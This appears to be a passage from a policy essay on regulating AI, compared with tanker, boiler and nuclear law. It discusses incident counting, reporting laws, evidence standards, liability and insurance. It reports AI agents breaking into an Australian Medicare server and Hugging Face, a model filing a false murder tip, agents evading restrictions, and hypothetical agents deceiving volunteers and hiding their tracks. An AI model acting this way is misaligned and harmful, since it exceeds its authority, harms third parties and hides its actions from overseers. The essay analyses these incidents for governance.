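METR puts the longest time horizon of public models at 27 hours. A fortyfold increase would bring it to about 1,080 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so these figures don't measure danger. The trend shouldn't be expected to continue unchanged for long, and it could get steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributes it to models trained to reason at length.

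A design rule for new AI models would take effect faster than the double-hull rule, which took decades to phase in because tankers last so long. Developers replace their leading models within months, so the rule would soon cover most models in use, apart from published weights that people had already downloaded. Most of the delay would come from writing the rule and deciding when to change it.

Boilers show how a detailed technical code can keep up with a changing product. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state soon adopted boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a model code a decade after the explosion. Engineers could write the code because they knew how pressure strains a cylinder:

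stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

A boiler with a radius of 0.5 metres, walls 10 millimetres thick and a pressure of 1 megapascal (about ten times that of the atmosphere) has a wall stress of 50 megapascals. If the steel tears at 400 megapascals, the safety margin is a factor of eight. Doubling the pressure requires walls twice as thick to keep the same margin. The formula therefore applied to boilers that nobody had built yet, and the society's committees could revise the rest of the code as materials and methods improved.

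A rule written for one version of a technology can end up covering later versions it doesn't suit, as happened with Britain's Red Flag Acts. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited the vehicle to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. That made some sense for heavy steam engines on roads full of horses. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker, and by the 1890s the law also applied to light motor cars, until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

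The human approval that Stanovsky and colleagues recommend for high-risk AI could become outdated in the same way. If a person must approve each step, an AI system can work only as fast as people can read. That limit may be sensible while nobody can predict the system's mistakes, but wasteful if better methods of checking arrive. A legislature could give the requirement an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone can still justify it. An expiry date would be harder to defend for a shutdown mechanism, because the reason for having the mechanism doesn't depend on how the model works.

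## Whether harms from AI can be seen and counted

Visible oil spills prompted tanker legislation, and over time they showed whether tankers were getting safer. A single wreck could prompt a law if its oil reached a rich country's coast. Measuring safety took hundreds of comparable spills, which ITOPF recorded in much the same way for decades. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, which changed American law, is one of 94 large spills in ITOPF's statistics for the 1980s.

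The tanker argument's fifth premise is that regulators can observe results well enough to correct their rules. Some AI incidents are now well documented, and one has led a government to plan new laws. But the available counts are too incomplete to show whether a rule is working. An event may go unnoticed, its cause may be unclear, or the harm may be spread thinly across many people or not have happened yet.

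### Break-ins that nobody noticed

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government institute, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent made the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

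OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and did so by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. A legal deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident could have shortened only the 29 days after OpenAI's first known record of the breach, about a third of the time between the breach and the email.

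Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reports that OpenAI's agents had entered a growing list of systems, largely without the company or the victims knowing for weeks or months. OpenAI learned of the July hack of Hugging Face only afterwards. It blamed poor monitoring and alarms, which it says it has since improved. It discovered the Australian breaches after that hack, according to its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The search for other cases covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). On 29 September the search found a sixth Australian government site, from which agents had taken non-public bushfire data in June.

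Unlike a tanker discharging oil at sea, AI agents leave logs, so OpenAI could find a break-in months later. But the developer owns those logs and decides how closely to search them. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no logs of what other people's copies of the model do.

The victim may also hold a record of the harm without recognising it. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false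 homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip easily, but before Anthropic told them, they had no reason to connect a piece of spam with an AI company.

### Outages with no agreed cause

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause.

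The NSA outage is harder to classify. The agency said the network went down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed security patches that followed an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws. If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage, but only by revealing flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. People who keep lists of AI incidents could reasonably disagree about whether to include it.

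Disputes about cause rarely affect ITOPF's spill counts, because it counts a spill whatever caused it, apart from acts of war. An AI incident is counted only after someone decides that AI caused it, so such disputes could affect a large share of any list of AI harms.

### Harm that falls thinly on many users

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), from Tech Policy Press, they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

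The lawsuits draw attention to the harm, but counting them does not measure it, because their number depends on how many families connect a death or a breakdown with a chatbot and find a lawyer. Some of the allegations may also turn out to be wrong.

National statistics would not necessarily reveal the harm either. Suppose that chatbots raised the number of suicides in the United States by 1%. About 49,000 people there die by suicide each year, so this would mean about 490 more deaths, a toll that would make any single accident notorious. But the yearly number rose by more than 2,000 between 2020 and 2021 alone, so ordinary variation could easily hide the increase. Chatbots may also talk some people out of suicide, and the total would show only the net effect. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, preferably with access to the conversations, which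 the developers hold. (Proving what caused one person's death in court is a separate difficulty.)

Small accidental spills account for little of the oil that tankers lose. But small harms from AI could add up to more than the dramatic ones, just as unseen operational discharges from tankers once put more oil into the sea than accidents did.

### A feared harm that has not happened

Many proposals for regulating frontier AI aim to prevent a disaster with no precedent, such as an epidemic started by someone who used a model to make a biological weapon. The absence of such an attack so far is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of an attack were 2% a year, the chance of five years without one would be about 90% (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90).

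Researchers can instead test whether AI gives people the skills they would need to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

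The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.6. So few people finished the core set that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to at least about 22%.

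This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one for people who already had some training. Models have also become much more capable since then. A laboratory trial takes months to run and publish, so its results usually apply to models that developers have already replaced.

### What the incident counts leave out

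Several organisations try to count AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects them largely from news reports, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists took more interest. The database has no measure of size comparable to the tonnes used for oil spills, so a faked video and a fatal crash can each count as one incident.

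Better detection can even make a successful rule look like a failure. The number of recorded incidents depends on two things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose 100 incidents happen each year and people detect 20% of them. A new law cuts the number of incidents to 75 but also raises the share detected to 40%. Recorded incidents then rise from 20 to 30, although the actual number has fallen by a quarter. ITOPF's early counts of medium-sized spills had a similar flaw, but it could rely on its counts of large spills instead.

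Developers' own disclosures are more detailed than news reports. OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, most of them from May or June. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. These accounts give the dates and often a cause. But a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, so the disclosures can't be used to rank developers by safety.

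Reporting laws could reduce this problem by putting every developer under the same duty. So far they cover only part of the harm.

| Rule | Deadline once the developer knows | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Injury or death after theft of weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
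| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Australia's planned standards | "Rapid" | Incidents including misaligned behaviour |

Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. An agent could therefore break into a government server without triggering that part of the law, which helps explain why the law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The 490 extra suicides in the example above would not qualify because they would not be a single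 incident.

The European rules are broader, but they were written for models that developers put on the market. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so it is unclear whether the rules would cover a similar breach in Europe. Australia's plans come closest to covering such a breach. Its standards would require companies to report "misaligned behaviour" that conflicts with their intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The underlying recommendation was more tentative, saying the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

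Broader definitions also have a drawback, because agents work around restrictions often enough that a duty to report every case might overwhelm the regulator with trivial ones. ITOPF uses a threshold of seven tonnes, which two people with the same measurements would apply in the same way, but they might easily disagree about whether an agent's behaviour was misaligned.

### Near misses and tests as substitutes for spills

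Regulators who can't wait for disasters could count near misses, events that might have caused serious harm but didn't. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report their own unintended mistakes can avoid some penalties. Near misses are far more common than disasters, which makes trends easier to detect. At seven spills a year, detecting a 25% drop after a new rule takes 16 years of data from before the rule and another 16 from after it. With 1,000 comparable near misses a year, about six weeks of data on each side would be enough.

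Near misses are a useful measure of progress only if they fall when disasters do. Among Aframax tankers, double hulls apparently reduced the likelihood of spills but not of accidents, so a regulator who treated accidents as near misses and counted them would have concluded that the second hull was useless. For AI, counting agents' attempts to get around a restriction might show whether training has made them better behaved. A regulator would learn little from that count about weight security or other barriers, which are meant to limit the damage when an agent misbehaves.

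Tests of models more closely resemble the engineers' calculations of expected outflow, but nobody has a theory for turning a test score into an expected amount of harm. Developers also need harder tests as models improve, so scores from different years may not be comparable in the way that tonnes of oil spilled in 1975 and 2015 are.

The premise comes closest to holding for break-ins by agents. A break-in is a definite event, the logs usually survive, and developers could report the number of agent runs so that others could calculate a rate. Regulators could even estimate how many cases everyone had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that a developer searches a set of logs and finds 40 break-ins, while an independent team searches the same logs and finds 30, of which 20 are also on the developer's list. The estimated total is:

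40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the two teams have found 50 break-ins, so about ten are probably still undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if some break-ins were hard for both teams to spot, perhaps because the agent had hidden its tracks. It would still be much better than a list of cases that companies chose to publish. No similar method is available for harm to chatbot users, because its cause is hard to establish, or for an epidemic that hasn't happened.

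### Whether to wait for evidence

If the record is this poor, legislators might reasonably want better evidence before they impose costly rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, takes the milder view that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that require heavy commitments.

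Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the existing evidence is biased, so policymakers who wait for more of it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some effects are also easier to study than others. Researchers can readily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler biases persist and are harder to measure.

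A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. Nine flights without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight, by the same calculation that regulators could use for safety tests.

Their proposal rests on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers go about it, as nutrition labels do. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which would produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments,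 protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only Brazil and the EU had fully adopted incident reporting.

One objection to these process rules is that 15 sets of paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the large companies have already promised to do much of the work. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which supporters of evidence-based policy should want. Their defence is convincing for incident reporting, which Bommasani and colleagues also favour, though without giving regulators a specific role in it. It is less convincing as a claim that process rules have almost no downside, because lengthy risk assessments can reassure officials without making anything safer, and a company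 that does only what the paperwork requires may stop looking for other dangers.

The events of 2026 support the case for required reporting. Companies now disclose much more than Microsoft did in 2023, but Australia still learned of the Medicare breach only after OpenAI had searched its own logs. The argument offers only limited support for design standards. A duty to install a shutdown mechanism imposes more than paperwork, so on this view its supporters would still need some evidence that it justified the burden. They could point to how the mechanism works, as supporters of the double hull did before it had a record, but supporters of a prescribed training method can't do the same.

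### When disasters have led to treaties

Even a minor AI incident can lead to changes in the law. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government still plans to create a dedicated regulator and penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly, and it may also make it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. These are national measures, however, and disasters have led to treaties much less reliably than to national laws.

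The international response to nuclear accidents has varied with the circumstances. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, none of it harmful to other countries, and led to domestic reforms but no treaty. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, on early notification of accidents and on assistance. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had experts and lawyers, and included the Soviet Union as a member. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

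Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before most of the feared harm had occurred. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy ozone, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then a UN body had done preparatory work for negotiations, and manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell. Legislators could act before a wave of skin cancers because chemists could explain how the gases destroyed ozone and satellites could measure the loss.

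Treaties therefore seem most likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a competent international body exists and a workable remedy is ready. The *Torrey Canyon* wreck met most of these conditions. It polluted two countries, nobody doubted where the oil came from, and the IMO's predecessor was already at work. The *Exxon Valdez* is an exception because its oil harmed only one country, but that country could impose its own rule on foreign ships. This pattern is drawn from a handful of famous cases, and it is easy to pick out the helpful conditions afterwards.

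The Medicare breach crossed a border, and OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible. But no international body for AI has the IAEA's standing, and the harm was too slight to force rival governments to cooperate. Detection was also weaker than after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, when workers at a Swedish power station noticed the fallout two days later, before Moscow had admitted to anything. Australian agencies missed the breach of their own server and learned of it from OpenAI.

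## Whether liability could discipline AI developers

A court can award damages for one break-in or one death without knowing how often AI causes harm. Liability could therefore work where regulators lack the statistics to judge a rule. A tanker's registered owner is strictly liable up to a limit and insured against that liability, with a shared fund for larger losses. AI developers currently face very little liability of this kind.

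### What victims can claim in the United States

Most American claims against an AI developer would be for negligence, which requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Voluntary standards can therefore acquire legal force without a new law, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also argues. But following common practice isn't always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Many tugs went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

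Developers would face stricter liability rules if courts classed AI models as products, or their development as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a town. Neither classification is settled. Courts have usually declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, and they rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. In 2025, however, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. According to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026), Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

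State governments have also begun to sue. Eight states sued in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, and California sued on 16 November 2026 over alleged harm to third parties. California alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, misleading the public and stonewalling investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

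California is seeking court orders, the return of improper gains, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If each incident were one violation, the penalty would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). That would matter about as little to OpenAI as MARPOL's small fines did to tanker owners. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion.

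### The gap in European law

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties in the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), but fines under the Act don't compensate victims.

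Victims may get more help from the EU's 1985 law on defective products, which legislators updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The update counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

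The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside these rules even if it happened in Europe next year. OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them, and only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies. A person whose AI agent sent their savings to a fraudster would also have no claim, because the loss would be purely financial. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing and development.

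### Negligence or strict liability

Strict liability gained support after the agent break-ins of 2026. Several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, had already made the case for strict liability, and he argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, it would ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests and safety training, but not whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood model. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to wait for better precautions if the best known ones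 aren't good enough.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that no developer can remove all the risk to digital infrastructure.

Ramakrishnan makes the main argument for a negligence standard in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which is that it takes better account of benefits that developers can't charge for. Suppose that a model brings society $10 billion of benefits a year and causes $3 billion of harm, while its developer makes a profit of $2 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion a year and withdraw the model, and society would lose a net benefit of $7 billion a year. Under negligence, the developer would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and could keep selling the model. Weil answers that customers will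 pay higher prices for a model if its benefits outweigh its risks. That covers benefits to customers, but not to others, such as patients who gain from a discovery that a customer publishes.

Negligence is harder on victims because they have to identify what the developer should have done differently, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong. Ramakrishnan would also let victims claim for some financial and emotional harm. Hugging Face could then probably reach a jury just by showing that OpenAI's agents had hacked it. This would be fairly close to strict liability in such cases, though the developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

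Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' markets. The objection about open-source models is serious, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies and often earn nothing from them. But exempting these developers would leave victims to bear their own losses.

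Ramakrishnan's greatest worry about both kinds of liability is that society relies on developers to discover new dangers, but a developer that fears lawsuits has less reason to look for them or tell anyone. An internal warning that a model might hack outsiders could become a victim's best evidence. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more incidents. This is the kind of gap we would expect if Ramakrishnan is right, though it doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits was the reason. He concludes that liability alone can be counterproductive, and wants officials or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

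### A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $20 million (0.1% × $20 billion). It bears just 2% of the expected harm, which limits its financial reason to prevent that harm. A one-ship company worth $40 million that risks a $250 million spill bears 16%.

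A safeguard that halved the risk would save society an average of $500 million a year, but the developer only $10 million. If it cost $60 million a year, the developer wouldn't buy it. Strict liability wouldn't change that, because it makes lawsuits easier to win but doesn't increase how much the developer can pay.

Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer charges less when the developer adopts the safeguard. Suppose the law limits the developer's liability to $200 billion and requires insurance for all of it, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $200 million a year (0.1% × $200 billion). If the insurer halves the premium when the developer adopts the safeguard, the developer saves $100 million and so has reason to spend the $60 million. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the developer saves nothing, so its incentive is even weaker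 than without insurance.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the safeguard | Adopts it at $60 million a year? | Adopts it at $150 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10 million | No | No |
| Insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | No | No |
| Insurance priced by risk | $100 million | Yes | No |
| Rule requiring the safeguard | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes |

If the safeguard cost $150 million a year, it would still be well worth the cost to society, but the developer would adopt it only if a rule required it. To write that rule, the regulator would have to know that the safeguard worked. Liability and risk-based premiums instead leave the choice of safeguards to developers and insurers, who may know more than the regulator.

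The tanker argument assumes that mandates add something to liability. For catastrophic harm, that premise seems even stronger for AI than for ships, but it is much weaker for ordinary harm. A developer worth $20 billion can pay a $20 million claim in full, so liability could give it the right incentive if victims could prove their cases. Smaller companies may be less able to pay. Kahn reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

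### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a limited harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Their injuries would justify ordinary damages. The deceit, which neither the drug company nor the developer wanted, would also justify punitive damages, because a similar system might do far more harm elsewhere.

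How well this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. In the example above, $980 billion of the possible harm is beyond the developer's means:

punitive damages per near miss = harm the developer couldn't pay for ÷ near misses per catastrophe

If there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the court would charge $980 million for each near miss, which the developer could pay. If there were only ten, the charge would be $98 billion each, nearly five times what the developer is worth. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do medicines. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage might cause no near misses at all.

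American courts may not be willing to award such sums. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. A punitive award of $980 million for a near miss that caused $1 million of actual harm would be 980 times the ordinary damages. A legislature could perhaps set a civil fine instead, but someone would still have to estimate how likely the near miss was to become a catastrophe. Coast Guard staff, who had decades of spills to learn from, gave widely varying answers to a similar question about ships.

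Punitive damages could also make Ramakrishnan's disclosure problem worse. A developer that found a minor break-in in its logs would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet if reporting it could cost $980 million instead of $1 million.

### Insured liability on the nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, independent researcher Cristian Trout proposes adapting the law on nuclear accidents to AI. Developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Their liability would have a limit, and they would have to insure against it.

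Insurance would also counter what economists call the winner's curse. The developers most willing to build a dangerous model tend to be those that most underestimate the danger. If the developer in the example thought the yearly risk was 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it would expect the safeguard to save it only $1 million. With insurance, it would pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of relying on its own.

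Weil objects that a limit makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, since harm above the limit costs the developer nothing. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a limit well above its assets, with matching insurance, is an improvement. This answer works for the developer worth $20 billion but not for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is worth well over $1 trillion. A $200 billion limit would give Alphabet less reason to be careful than ordinary liability would. Trout doubts that a much higher limit would make developers more careful, and expects it mainly to make them do less.

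Insurers also must be able to tell safe developers from dangerous ones, which the shipowners' clubs often failed to do around 1980. Trout expects AI insurers to do better because they would have to pool their money to cover such large losses. They therefore wouldn't be competing, and could fund safety research without worrying that rivals would copy it. American nuclear insurers already send specialised engineers to inspect power plants. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body once shared its unheeded warnings with a company's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's top executives.

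Nuclear engineers understand how reactors fail, but nobody can yet say how much a given monitor or training method reduces the risk from a frontier model. An AI insurer might therefore charge careful and careless developers much the same. Such insurance would leave victims better off but give developers little extra reason to be careful.

So far, insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so an ordinary business liability policy may no longer cover claims involving it. Some specialist insurers sell cover for losses from AI errors. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's insurance for new AI risks at up to $300 million, and possibly much less. Even $300 million is 0.15% of the $200 billion in the example. Terms may have changed since the break-ins of 2026.

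Losses too large for one insurer would need a pool like the one that oil receivers finance. For nuclear accidents, Tran describes how the Paris Convention sets minimum tiers of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together. That €1.5 billion would cover only a tiny part of a trillion-dollar loss. A government could finance a pool for AI with a levy on the revenue of developers or cloud companies. Like the oil levy, it would help victims but would not reward safe behaviour.

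### When a user, a deployer and a model all contribute

A tanker has one registered owner, so lawmakers could easily decide whom to hold liable. Harm from AI may involve the developer, a company that adapted the model, another that hosts it and the person who used it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require each of them to secure the systems it controls. This is a sensible way to divide duties, but a victim who can't see inside those systems may not know whose failure caused the harm.

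An AI agent can cause harm even when none of the people involved has done anything clearly wrong. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and covers its tracks so well that even a careful user wouldn't notice. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. The developer would have to pay if the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

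The table applies negligence, SB 358 and Trout's proposal to three cases, assuming the harm is large enough for Trout's rules to cover it.

| Case | Negligence | SB 358 | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent commits fraud that its user couldn't foresee | Developer, if the victim can identify a missing precaution | Developer | Developer |
| A criminal tricks a model into helping with an attack | Criminal, and perhaps the developer if its safeguards were poor | No new claim against the developer | Developer |
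| A company removes a model's safeguards and sells the result | Company, and perhaps the developer | No new claim against the developer if the company could foresee the harm | Developer |

Courts applying the same negligence rule could disagree about whether the developer is liable for the criminal's attack. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, misuse by someone else usually protects the defendant only if it was unforeseeable. AI companies publicly warn about misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable crimes, and might do the same for AI developers. Nuclear law is stricter, because a plant operator with inadequate security is liable for harm that intruders cause, according to Kierans and colleagues.

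Trout's proposal is the simplest for victims, but the company that removed the safeguards would pay nothing. Faure and Wang make the same objection to channelling in tanker law. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. That argument isn't convincing when another company has deliberately disabled the developer's safeguards. Lawmakers could let the developer pay the victims first and then recover the money from that company, much as a tanker owner can.

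None of these rules would help a victim who never learns that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. Liability is more promising for break-ins by a developer's own AI agents, where the developer is also the user and has the logs.

### Certification and the loss of a cap

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers some protection from lawsuits in exchange for supervision. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could no longer sue the developer over its customers' misuse of a model. Several bodies would compete, so that governments could learn which methods worked.

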